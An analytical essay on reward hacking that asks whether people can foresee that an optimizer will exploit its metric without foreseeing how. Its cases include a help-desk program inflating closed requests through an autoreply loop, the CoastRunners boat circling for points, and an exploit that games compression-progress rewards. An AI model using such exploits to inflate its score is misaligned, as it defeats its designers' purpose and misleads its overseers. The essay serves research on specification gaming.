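# Predicting that a loophole will be found without predicting which loophole

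## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Designers of automated systems, like managers and regulators, often cannot measure what they want directly, so they measure something close to it and reward whatever raises that number. Sometimes the number rises but the thing they wanted does not. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about monetary policy. The popular wording is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Researchers in artificial intelligence call their version reward hacking or specification gaming. People who have just watched it happen often say they expected the measure to be gamed, but not in that way.

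People who say they knew a loophole would be found, but not which one, are taking credit for predicting trouble and excusing their failure to predict its form. Most listeners will take the excuse to mean that nobody could have predicted the form. People usually make this remark after the event, when hindsight bias (the tendency to judge a known outcome more predictable than it was) may have affected their judgment, so their word alone is not enough to establish either claim. We can test both claims, but only after we settle exactly what the speaker claims to have known and what "could have" means.

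### An invented help desk

Suppose a company hands its help desk to a learning program. Each customer e-mail opens a request, and the program earns a point for every request it closes. Before the launch, three people each add a prediction to the planning document. The director writes that the program will find some way to cheat. The head of support writes that it will close requests without solving them. The accountant writes that it will find a way to make more requests to close.

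The figures reach a record in August, when some customers are on holiday and have automatic replies turned on. Each time the program closes a request, the customer gets a notice by e-mail. The automatic reply to that notice opens a new request, which the program closes, sending another notice. Most of the desk's requests now come from a few hundred customers who are away, while the other customers are still waiting.

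The *metric*, or *proxy*, is the quantity measured in place of what the designer wants, here closed requests instead of solved problems. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for ways to raise a metric, such as the help-desk program, an evolutionary search or a salesman on commission. An *exploit* is a way of scoring high on the metric that defeats the designer's purpose, and the *loophole* is the gap that allows it. *Reward hacking* is an AI system's use of an exploit in its reward or its task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected around 60 cases, and their *Specification gaming* (2020) describes a simple real one. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised that face.

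A surprising solution is not necessarily an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts, but it was just what AlphaGo's designers wanted. The two kinds of novelty lie on a spectrum, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart, so calling a solution an exploit always depends on someone's account of the task's purpose.

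Mathematical definitions state the purpose explicitly as a second, "true" reward. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy hackable if one policy (a complete rule for how an agent acts) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. This condition is weak because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether the policy that comes out of training does well or badly. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well under some reference policy, and checks whether the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. For the help desk, this means counting whether the trained program solves fewer problems than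 the old staff did. It is easy to forecast that a loophole exists, so the forecast worth testing is that the optimizer will find one and use it.

### Three levels of forecast

The director made the *general prediction* that the program would find some exploit, and he was right. The head of support and the accountant each named an *exploit type*, a pattern that recurs across systems. The accountant chose the right one, since the program created the things it earned points for processing. But nobody named the *particular exploit*, the loop of closing notices and automatic replies, so even the accountant could not have told anyone what to switch off.

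The head of support was right that the program would find a loophole but wrong about the type. Her case is less clear-cut because, as she might point out, the program did close requests without solving them. But those requests contained no problem to solve. An auditor who followed her warning would have looked for customers whose complaints the program had closed too early and found none.

The accountant didn't need to know anything about e-mail to write her line. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces so it would have more to hand in. Anyone who knows that story can guess that something similar could happen at a help desk. Rudner and Toner advise decision-makers to ask what kinds of perverse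 behaviour the objective could encourage in any proposed use of machine learning, and often a planner can name only the kind.

A forecaster who correctly predicts a type of exploit deserves more credit the more narrowly the type is defined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into four classes, according to whether the model exploits surface features that please the evaluator, shortcuts that skip the real work, the evaluator itself, or the surrounding tools, logs and tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has six categories for AI agents that use software tools, one of which includes forging the marker that shows a required step as complete. Predicting "one of the four classes" carries almost no risk of being wrong, while predicting a forged marker for a certain step of a certain workflow comes close to naming the particular exploit.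 There is no natural boundary between a type and a particular exploit, so the forecaster has to fix the wording before the event. Afterwards it is too easy to find a description broad enough to cover both the prediction and what happened.

A forecast's level of detail also limits what a designer can do about the loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a set of 89 command-line tasks with planted loopholes, varies its instructions to AI agents according to how much the designer knows. A designer who does not know the hack can only ask the agent not to cheat. One with partial information can add clues about what to avoid, and one with full knowledge can name the vulnerability and forbid its use.

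### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

The loop of automatic replies was *unforeseen*. The planning document shows that none of the three named it before it happened. Calling the loop *unforeseeable* would mean that nobody could have named it, which is meaningless unless we specify who is searching, what information they have and how much effort they make.

Whether a loophole is foreseeable depends on how much the predictor knows and how much effort they put in. With no information and no effort, everything is unforeseeable. The director, who has no idea how the mail gateway works, will not name the loop in ten minutes. The engineer who installed the gateway would probably think of automatic replies if she spent an afternoon listing every event that opens a request, because mail administrators have long had to guard against two machines answering each other. If a tester let the program train for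 a week on a copy of the whole system, with simulated customers, the loop might turn up in the logs. Very little is unforeseeable with that much information and effort, although by then the search has already taken place in a harmless setting.

The standard also needs a limit on the length of the list. An engineer who lists four thousand things that might go wrong, including the loop, has in some sense named it, but nobody could have acted on her list. A usable standard might be "among the first twenty exploits that a competent mail engineer would write down in a day". The choice of twenty is debatable, but without some such figure the standard is too vague to test.

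Krakovna and colleagues remark that the false assumptions behind an exploit are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer". This explains why exploits go unforeseen, but we can infer very little from it about what would have occurred to someone else who was looking for them.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

A forecast may be worth something even if it names no particular event. A weak chess player facing a master can predict defeat without predicting the moves, and few people would call that forecast empty. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended such forecasts in his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), where he called them "pattern predictions". They describe some general attributes of what will form but say nothing about the individual elements.

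Hayek's main subject was markets. Prices depend on what every buyer and seller knows, and no observer can collect all of that. An economist can therefore write equations for how prices relate to one another but can never obtain all the values needed to calculate them. The equations still limit what the prices can be. Hayek also gives the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's state of attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find those things out. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will still soon recognize which one is being played, and will know what kinds of action to expect and what kinds not to expect.

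A forecast of a kind of event has content only because it excludes other kinds. Hayek thought pattern predictions were second best, but he insisted that observation could refute them. He said his own theory of unemployment, for example, would be false if a general rise in wages did not lead to unemployment while the money supply stayed constant. Scott Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* turns the idea into a scale, which runs from 0 for a statement that rules out nothing to 1 for a forecast that rules out every possible event but one. The director's line about the help desk is near the bottom of this scale, the accountant's is partway up, and a memo about automatic replies would have been close to the top.

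Scheall also separates two reasons why a forecast stops short of 1, and the distinction applies well to exploits. Sometimes the forecaster has an adequate theory but lacks data, as when the accountant knew the pattern but not what the mail gateway did. More inspection helps in that case. Sometimes the theory itself is incomplete, and more inspection may do nothing. A forecaster who had never met the idea that an optimizer might manufacture the units it is scored on could miss the loop even with the gateway's full documentation.

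### What would count against the general prediction

The general prediction is false if a strong optimizer pushes hard on a metric and the real goal keeps rising with it. At the help desk, the director would have been wrong if closed requests tripled over a year, solved problems also tripled according to a survey, and an auditor with access to all the logs found no trick.

Nothing in the mathematics forbids such an outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, treat the metric *M* as the sum of the goal *G* and a discrepancy, and model harder optimization as keeping only the cases in which *M* exceeds an ever higher threshold *m*. Suppose that goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Then, for high thresholds, the expected goal grows in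 proportion to *m*:

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the discrepancy, and *c* is their covariance. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, raising the threshold by ten points raises the expected goal by about eight. Among the selected cases, the correlation between metric and goal falls towards zero, but the goal still rises, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve) and large discrepancies tend to go with small values of the goal, so the expected goal falls towards zero as the metric rises. Which case a designer faces depends on the discrepancy, but they note that in real settings the designer can observe neither the discrepancy nor the goal.

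Skalse and colleagues also have a result about proxies that can't be hacked, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form. If an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, then under a mild condition there is always a non-trivial proxy that differs from the true reward and that no policy on the list can hack.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the general prediction holds in toy problems. They generated grid worlds, random decision problems and branching trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. Then they raised the optimization pressure step by step. The true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". Wang and colleagues,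 by contrast, describe reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The 19.3% is not a reliable estimate for real systems, because the problems were tiny and the rewards were random rather than designed by an engineer. But the result does show that the general prediction can fail, so the claim that reward hacking is inevitable needs evidence.

If no exploit has appeared, someone who made the general prediction can always say that the optimizer was too weak or that nobody has noticed the exploit. Both replies can be reasonable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes proxies that show no sign of failure under weak optimization and then fail sharply once stronger optimization goes beyond the range in which proxy and goal went together. But if the forecaster can use these replies without limit, the prediction no longer rules out any outcome. Scheall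 makes the same point about theories in general, which an ad hoc hypothesis can always rescue. To avoid this, the forecaster can specify in advance the amount of training, an independent measure of the goal, and a date.

### Four questions

A case in which somebody says "but not like that" therefore needs evidence on four points.

1. What was on record before the exploit appeared? Documents with an earlier date count, and memories of having expected it do not.
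2. Did people already know the exploit type from other systems?
3. What would it have taken to name the particular exploit: who would have had to look, at what information, and for how long?
4. Did anyone name it?

For the help desk, the answer to the first question is three lines in a planning document. The answer to the second is yes, at least from the dolphin example. The third answer is probably one mail engineer and an afternoon, and the fourth is no.

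## Why a loophole can be expected before anyone can name it

The help desk director's prediction came true even though he had no idea how the mail gateway worked. He may have been lucky, but several writers on AI have argued, usually with chess as their example, that anyone facing a capable optimizer should expect to be in his position, confident about the result without knowing the method.

### The chess argument

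In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. None of its programmers could have beaten him, so none of them could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves. A programmer who could predict them could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move at every turn.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the name "Vinge's principle" for the general rule that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would already be that smart. Arbital is a now-archived online encyclopedia of AI alignment, much of it written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

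The programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, because they had written the rule by which it ranked positions. So they could predict the outcome of a game better than they could predict the moves. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As the program gets stronger, the observer becomes less sure of its actions and surer of the outcome.

It should seem odd that an observer can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves, since a chess game consists only of moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, the observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. (These probabilities can easily be well calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves, the observer can give each one 5%, although that forecast is useless.) RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. The observer therefore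 assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on any single turn, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose that in each of 40 positions the observer assigns a 30% probability to the move Deep Blue would choose. RandomBlue will play that move about 12 times. In the other 28 positions it will play another move the observer thought possible, and a few of those moves will be blunders.

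Suppose the observer's opponent sacrifices its queen, a move to which he had given a 1% probability. If the opponent is Deep Blue, it rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the move the observer thought best. He has probably overlooked something and should lower his estimate of his own chances of winning. If the opponent is RandomBlue, it picked a 1% move by chance, and the observer has won a queen.

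The two cases differ because the observer cannot work out everything that follows from the rules. If he could, his beliefs about the moves would settle his beliefs about the result. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in answering the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They use the chess program Stockfish 17 as their example. The rules of chess fix every possible game, but no player can examine them all, so players can learn something about the game from a stronger player's surprising move. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AI systems acting in the world get smarter, it will be easier to predict that they will reach their goals, even though their steps will be harder to predict.

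In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the first half of the argument as a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy limits the claim to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently" and allows that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.

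Vinge's principle rules out predicting *all* of a stronger player's moves, but an exploit may be just one of them. A club player who can't follow Deep Blue's plans can still see that it is about to recapture a piece. Similarly, the principle doesn't rule out a designer naming the one trick that turns out to matter. It also limits only what people can work out in their heads, so it doesn't apply to a programmer who predicts Deep Blue's moves by running a copy of it. He can do that without being a grandmaster.

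Arbital adds that the unpredictability may disappear if a domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the best play cannot lose, even to a superhuman opponent. Some outcomes can also be firmly ruled out in well-understood domains. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

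An observer can sometimes predict the kind of method too. In an Arbital example, someone who finds an alien machine full of superconducting cables can guess that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. The accountant at the help desk reasoned similarly that more requests would be useful to anything that earns points by closing requests, however it got them.

### When the highest score is a bad one

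Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win, and it won without cheating. The chess argument predicts only that a strong optimizer will score highly on its metric, which is a good outcome if the metric matches the designer's purpose. To predict an exploit, one also needs a reason to think that the highest-scoring behavior is something the designer would not want.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out the situation in symbols. Let *U* be the quantity that the programmer tells the AI to maximize, and *V* what the programmer actually values. The programmer considers a set of options *A*. The AI searches a larger set *B*, which contains everything in *A* and more. The trouble arises in four steps:

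1. Among the options in *A*, the one with the highest expected *U* is π₁.
2. The programmer sees that π₁ is also good by the standard of *V*, and concludes that maximizing *U* is a fine idea.
3. But *B* contains an option π₀, which the programmer never considered, with E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁].
4. And π₀ yields much less *V* than π₁, or does outright harm.

For the help desk, π₁ is solving problems quickly and π₀ is the loop of automatic replies.

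Step 3 is easy to defend. The best score in a set can never be lower than the best score in a smaller set inside it, and when the larger set has vastly more options, it would be a strange coincidence if the programmer had already thought of the best one. Step 4 doesn't follow from this, because the best option in *B* might be a better way to serve customers that nobody had thought of.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect step 4, and credits the argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an optimizer maximizes some features of a solution, it tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested training AI systems to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people as the guide. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal rewards a larger number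 of smiles but doesn't constrain their size. Halving the diameter of each face lets the same amount of material make eight times as many, so maximizing the number means making the faces as small as physics allows.

This argument works only if the designer has left out something important. Arbital accepts that if human values were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme solution would be exactly what people wanted. Most designers would admit that they have left something out, and the company with the help desk left something out when it counted closed requests. But an omission makes step 4 likely, but not certain. People may not mind if an unconstrained feature reaches an extreme, and in some tasks the highest score requires the thing that the designer forgot to mention.

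The schema also explains why a test before launch may miss the loophole. If the system has fewer options during development than it will have later, π₀ may not be among them, and in that case testers will see the system choose π₁.

### The compression machine

In 2009 someone found an exploit of this sort in a proposed reward before anyone had built a system to use it. The proposal came from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, who had been working on artificial curiosity since 1990. A learner can compress its observations when it finds regularities in them, because it can store the rule in place of the data. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber equated how interesting something is with how fast the learner's compression of it improves. The reward for a moment of learning is the number of bits saved:

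reward = (length of the record under the old compressor) − (length of the same record under the new one)

A robot in a dark room gets no reward because it has nothing left to compress. It also gets none from pure noise, which no compressor can shorten. It gets a lot of reward from music whose patterns it is just starting to learn.

Schmidhuber presented this idea on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital, he proposed gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and gave science and art as examples of what it would motivate. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that this goal would also motivate the AI to build devices that generate a secret key, use it to encrypt a highly regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveal the key.

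To see why this works, suppose that the stream is a billion ones. After encryption it looks like noise, so the AI needs about a billion bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key, which might be 256 bits long. The AI can now replace the record with the description "a billion ones, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits once the AI has stored the encryption program. It has saved nearly a billion bits and learned nothing interesting. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

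Over its lifetime, an agent can save at most the bits it takes in plus the bits its original program occupied. Almost every bit the device emits becomes a saved bit, so hardly anything could score higher. Astronomy scores much lower, because a good part of what a telescope records is noise that no theory can remove.

The evidence for the exchange comes only from Yudkowsky's own circle, and Arbital's account includes no answer from Schmidhuber. The New Atlantis (2009), an American magazine that blogged the conference live, confirms the talk and its main idea but doesn't mention the question. It describes a theory of human curiosity, art and humour, with nothing about the most moral goal for an AI. This matters because the device is a very strong objection to compression gain as an AI's only goal, but a much weaker one if compression gain is one drive among several. The New Atlantis later reported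 that videos of most of the talks, including Schmidhuber's, were online, so someone could check the story against a recording.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) provides better evidence that people could find the exploit from the definition alone. It describes a very similar exploit and credits it to Steve Rayhawk, who told Looks about it in 2009. A pseudorandom generator (a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking sequence) turns a seed of *n* bits into 2*n* bits. An agent with limited computing power needs about 2*n* bits to store the sequence until it reads the seed, after which it needs only about *n*. This saves about *n* bits, and the saving grows without limit as the seed gets longer. Looks does not say when in 2009 he heard this, or whether Rayhawk and Yudkowsky had talked, so the two may not have made their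 discoveries independently.

Looks also works out when the exploit fails. If the agent counts only the length of a description and ignores the time needed to run it, the seed is worthless. The agent could already have used about *n* bits to store a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits the beginning of the sequence. If running time carries a small (logarithmic) penalty, the seed saves only about log *n* bits. But Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents that don't have the computing time to try every seed, and the exploit works on those agents. Looks proposes weighting the data by importance, so that compressing faces or books counts and compressing the generator's output does not. He thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion, which suggests that Schmidhuber had heard the objection by then.

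In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) still use compression progress, now as something a learner predicts before it puts effort into a problem. They prove that under two standard assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the length of the search since the last one. A learner that followed this rule would soon give up on an encrypted stream. But the proof treats the data as drawn from a general distribution, in which strings with a late breakthrough are rare. An agent that builds the encrypting device knows that a late breakthrough is coming because it arranged it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that knowledge of the content can change the forecast.

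An older way to make an agent curious, which Schmidhuber himself used around 1990, is to reward it for its prediction errors. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it will never learn to predict. Rewarding compression progress closes that loophole because static never becomes compressible. The encrypting device defeats this fix by emitting static that becomes compressible on cue. This fits what Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern, in which designers forbid one bad option and the next-highest-scoring option is often very similar.

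A person without access to a running system did name a particular exploit, so it can be done. This is weaker evidence that people can name the exploit that will occur, because nobody has trained an agent on this reward and watched what it does. A learner of modest ability probably wouldn't invent cryptography. It might find a cruder source of noise that clears up at intervals, which neither Yudkowsky nor Rayhawk described.

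### A proof that the loophole exists

Yudkowsky found his exploit by thinking about one particular reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved something about nearly all rewards. They write *J*₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) for the same thing under another. The pair is then hackable, in the sense already defined, if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

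*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2), so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

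If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the problem goes away only as long as the robot must settle on one selection of rooms and stick to it. In that case, no two of the eight possible selections come out in opposite orders under the proxy and the true reward. But Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent can use any policy, including those that involve chance, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either one of the rewards gives every policy the same score, or both rank all policies in exactly the same order. This result holds for any environment with a finite number of states and actions.

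The proof is short for an agent that may toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A second robot cleans the whole house on some days, scoring 2 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward, and does nothing on the others, scoring 0 on both. It would match the first robot's true reward by working one day in three, and its proxy score by never working. If it works at a rate between these two, say one day in six, it averages 2/6 on the proxy, which is better than the first robot, and 3/6 on the true reward, which is worse. The same construction works whenever the two matching fractions differ for any policy. It fails only if they always agree, which means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The proof takes more work for policies that choose afresh at each step, but it also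 relies on the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation.

So almost any metric has a loophole in this sense, and we can know that without examining the system. The proof supplies two policies, but calculating them requires the true reward in numerical form, and a designer who had that would have used it as the metric.

It takes much more to show that training will find a loophole than to show that one exists. A learning algorithm that is any good at raising the proxy would not stop at cleaning one day in six. It would go on to clean the attic and bedroom every day, for a proxy score of 2 and a true reward of at least 2 out of 3, so the house would be mostly clean despite the loophole. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Many of the policies that make a pair hackable have a low proxy score and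 a high true reward, and an optimizer is unlikely to find them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom every day scores 2 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If it also cleaned the kitchen but skipped the bedroom one day in ten, it would score 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 on the true reward. The theorem guarantees that some such pair of policies exists, but it puts no lower limit on how much the owner loses.

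Loopholes can exist far more often than they are found, as the toy experiments by Karwowski and colleagues show. Two random rewards almost never rank all policies alike, so practically every pair must have been hackable, yet the true reward fell below its peak in only about a fifth of the runs. The director predicted that a loophole would be found, and the theorem doesn't show whether his help desk is one of the cases where that happens.

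Restricting the policies to a finite list makes the unhackable proxies mentioned earlier possible, but the designer still has to find one. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, and the proxy pays 1 for each room cleaned. No selection of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom outscores one that cleans only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although the owner would prefer the clean kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. Few owners could say whether their kitchen is worth two or three times as much as their attic, so the designer may not be able to tell whether the proxy can be hacked.

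Skalse and colleagues conclude that in practice people must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of policies or by controlling the optimization. In the earlier schema, a company that lets its program choose only among ten vetted procedures has shrunk *B* until it equals *A*. This leaves no option that the designers haven't considered, which also rules out an unexpectedly good one like Move 37.

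### Exploits found by simple learners

The chess argument assumes an optimizer that is better than its designers at the task. Many of the best-known exploits came from optimizers that weren't. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block had no expertise in engineering, and the program that drove a boat in circles for points in the game CoastRunners had learned about racing only by trial and error. Their designers could easily have understood both tricks, so Vinge's principle can't explain why nobody named them in advance.

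The number of trials can explain much of why a loophole is predictable before anyone can name it. Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in one attempt out of 100,000. A learner that makes a million attempts will find it about ten times, and the chance of never finding it is less than one in 20,000. A designer who imagined twenty random behaviours would have a one in 5,000 chance of including it. When the learner finds the exploit, its score rises, and training makes the behaviour more frequent. This process requires many fast trials but almost no understanding. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital that says an AI might surprise people by searching a different part of the search space than they do, while being less competent overall.

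If an exploit came about this way, the task's designers could have found it too, by training a learner that needs little compute on a copy of the task. This might not work for a superhuman optimizer, because a weaker learner could miss what the stronger one will find, and the designers might not understand the exploit even if they saw it.

The other half of the chess argument holds up better. An untrained learner resembles RandomBlue, in that its odd actions are due to chance. Training selects actions by their reward, so an odd action that a trained system keeps repeating is more like Deep Blue's queen sacrifice. It probably scores well for a reason the observer hasn't seen yet. A manager who notices that the help-desk program spends most of its day on customers who are on holiday should check what reward it gets from them before assuming that it is broken.

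People also don't picture behaviours at random. Arbital calls their mistake "missing the weird alternative" and offers a rival explanation for it, which is that the mind looks for normal and desirable options. Asked how a machine might produce smiles, people think of ways they would like, such as making someone happy. On this account, Schmidhuber missed the encrypting device because it was weird and appealed to him less than art and science did.

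The scene at the conference fits this explanation fairly well. To name the device, Yudkowsky needed only to want to break the proposal and to know some cryptography. Hostility alone was not enough. The New Atlantis's blogger also disliked the theory, but he attacked compression as an account of art, objecting that a Jackson Pollock painting is hardly a stripped-down essence of anything. He didn't ask what a machine would do to collect the reward.

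But Schmidhuber had also looked at unattractive options. By 2008 his definition already excluded pure noise, which is dull and undesirable, so he must have considered at least one way an agent could collect a reward for nothing. Arbital presents the explanation as a suggestion, without an experiment to support it, and one side's story about a single afternoon can't establish how people in general search.

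The explanations lead to different advice. Asking designers to try harder will achieve little if they miss exploits because the optimizer is cleverer than they are. But if they miss exploits because they look for good options, it takes little effort to have someone look for bad ones. At the help desk, that person would have had to be the mail engineer, because the head of support and the accountant looked for bad options and still missed the loop.

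## The boat that circled for points

The help desk is invented, so nobody can check how long its mail engineer would have needed. CoastRunners is a real case with an unusually good record from before the exploit was reported, because one of the two people who reported it had published a list of the sources of reward hacking six months earlier.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the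 goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games for learning systems.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear a while after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than human players' average, and higher than any boat can get by completing the course normally.

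The loop's margin over racing was fairly small. If the human players mostly finished the race, the best normal race scores at least their average, so the loop beat it by at most 20 percent. If the targets had taken a quarter longer to reappear, and the agent's score had fallen in proportion, racing would have been the better strategy.

### The list from June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had made the general prediction in June. It suggested that reward hacking may be "a deep and general problem" and predicted that such hacking would become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. It also noted that learning agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches, and listed six ways the problem can arise.

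| Source of reward hacking | Example or mechanism | Does it describe the boat? |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | No, the game counted every hit correctly |
| Complicated systems | More complex agents have more bugs and more strategies for reaching them | Hardly, since reappearing targets look like a feature of the game |
| Abstract rewards | A learned judge of success gives very high marks to odd inputs | No, the points follow a fixed rule |
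| Goodhart's law | A robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain | Yes, loosely |
| Feedback loops | Popular advertisements appear in larger type and so become more popular | No, a hit doesn't make later hits worth more |
| Environmental embedding | A program that plays board games tampers with the sensor that counts its score | No, the boat left the counter alone |

The entry on Goodhart's law covers cases where the reward seems highly correlated with success at the task until something optimizes it strongly. The boat fits this description, since people who are trying to win hit more targets the further they get, so among human players a high score goes with a good race. But nearly every other reward hack fits it too, and a forecast that broad deserves little credit. A reviewer who applied the entry to CoastRunners would have asked whether the score could rise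 without progress in the race. That question is useful, but it is too general to lead a reviewer to check what happens to a target after a boat has hit it.

The closest match to the boat's behavior is outside the list, in the paragraph that introduces the problem. Amodei and colleagues write there that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The accountant made the same prediction about the help desk. The boat waited where the game would restore its targets instead of creating them itself, so a reader would have had to generalize from making new messes to being rewarded repeatedly for the same thing, which is not a large step.

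"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests capping the reward, which comes close to the boat's case. It adds that the cap might have to apply to the total reward rather than the reward at each moment. If OpenAI had capped the score at what a full course yields, the circling boat would have stopped earning points once it reached the cap, but it would still have had no reason to finish the course.

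Amodei had already published the general prediction, along with something close to the right type of exploit, when he co-wrote a post admitting that his team had trusted the score. OpenAI did not report who chose the game, or whether anyone with Amodei's list in mind had examined how it awards points, so the evidence fits equally well whether the team looked and missed the loop or never looked. Clark and Amodei don't claim to have expected an exploit in this game, whereas the help desk director predicted trouble with his own metric.

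### A bicycle in 1998

This type of exploit was at least eighteen years old by then. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). An untrained agent that wobbles at random will practically never get that far, so a reward only for arriving teaches it nothing. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

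In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides for a university class, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on their first experiments. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The passage doesn't give the exact formula, but suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half, without a penalty. Ten laps then earn as much as the whole ride to the goal, and eleven earn more.

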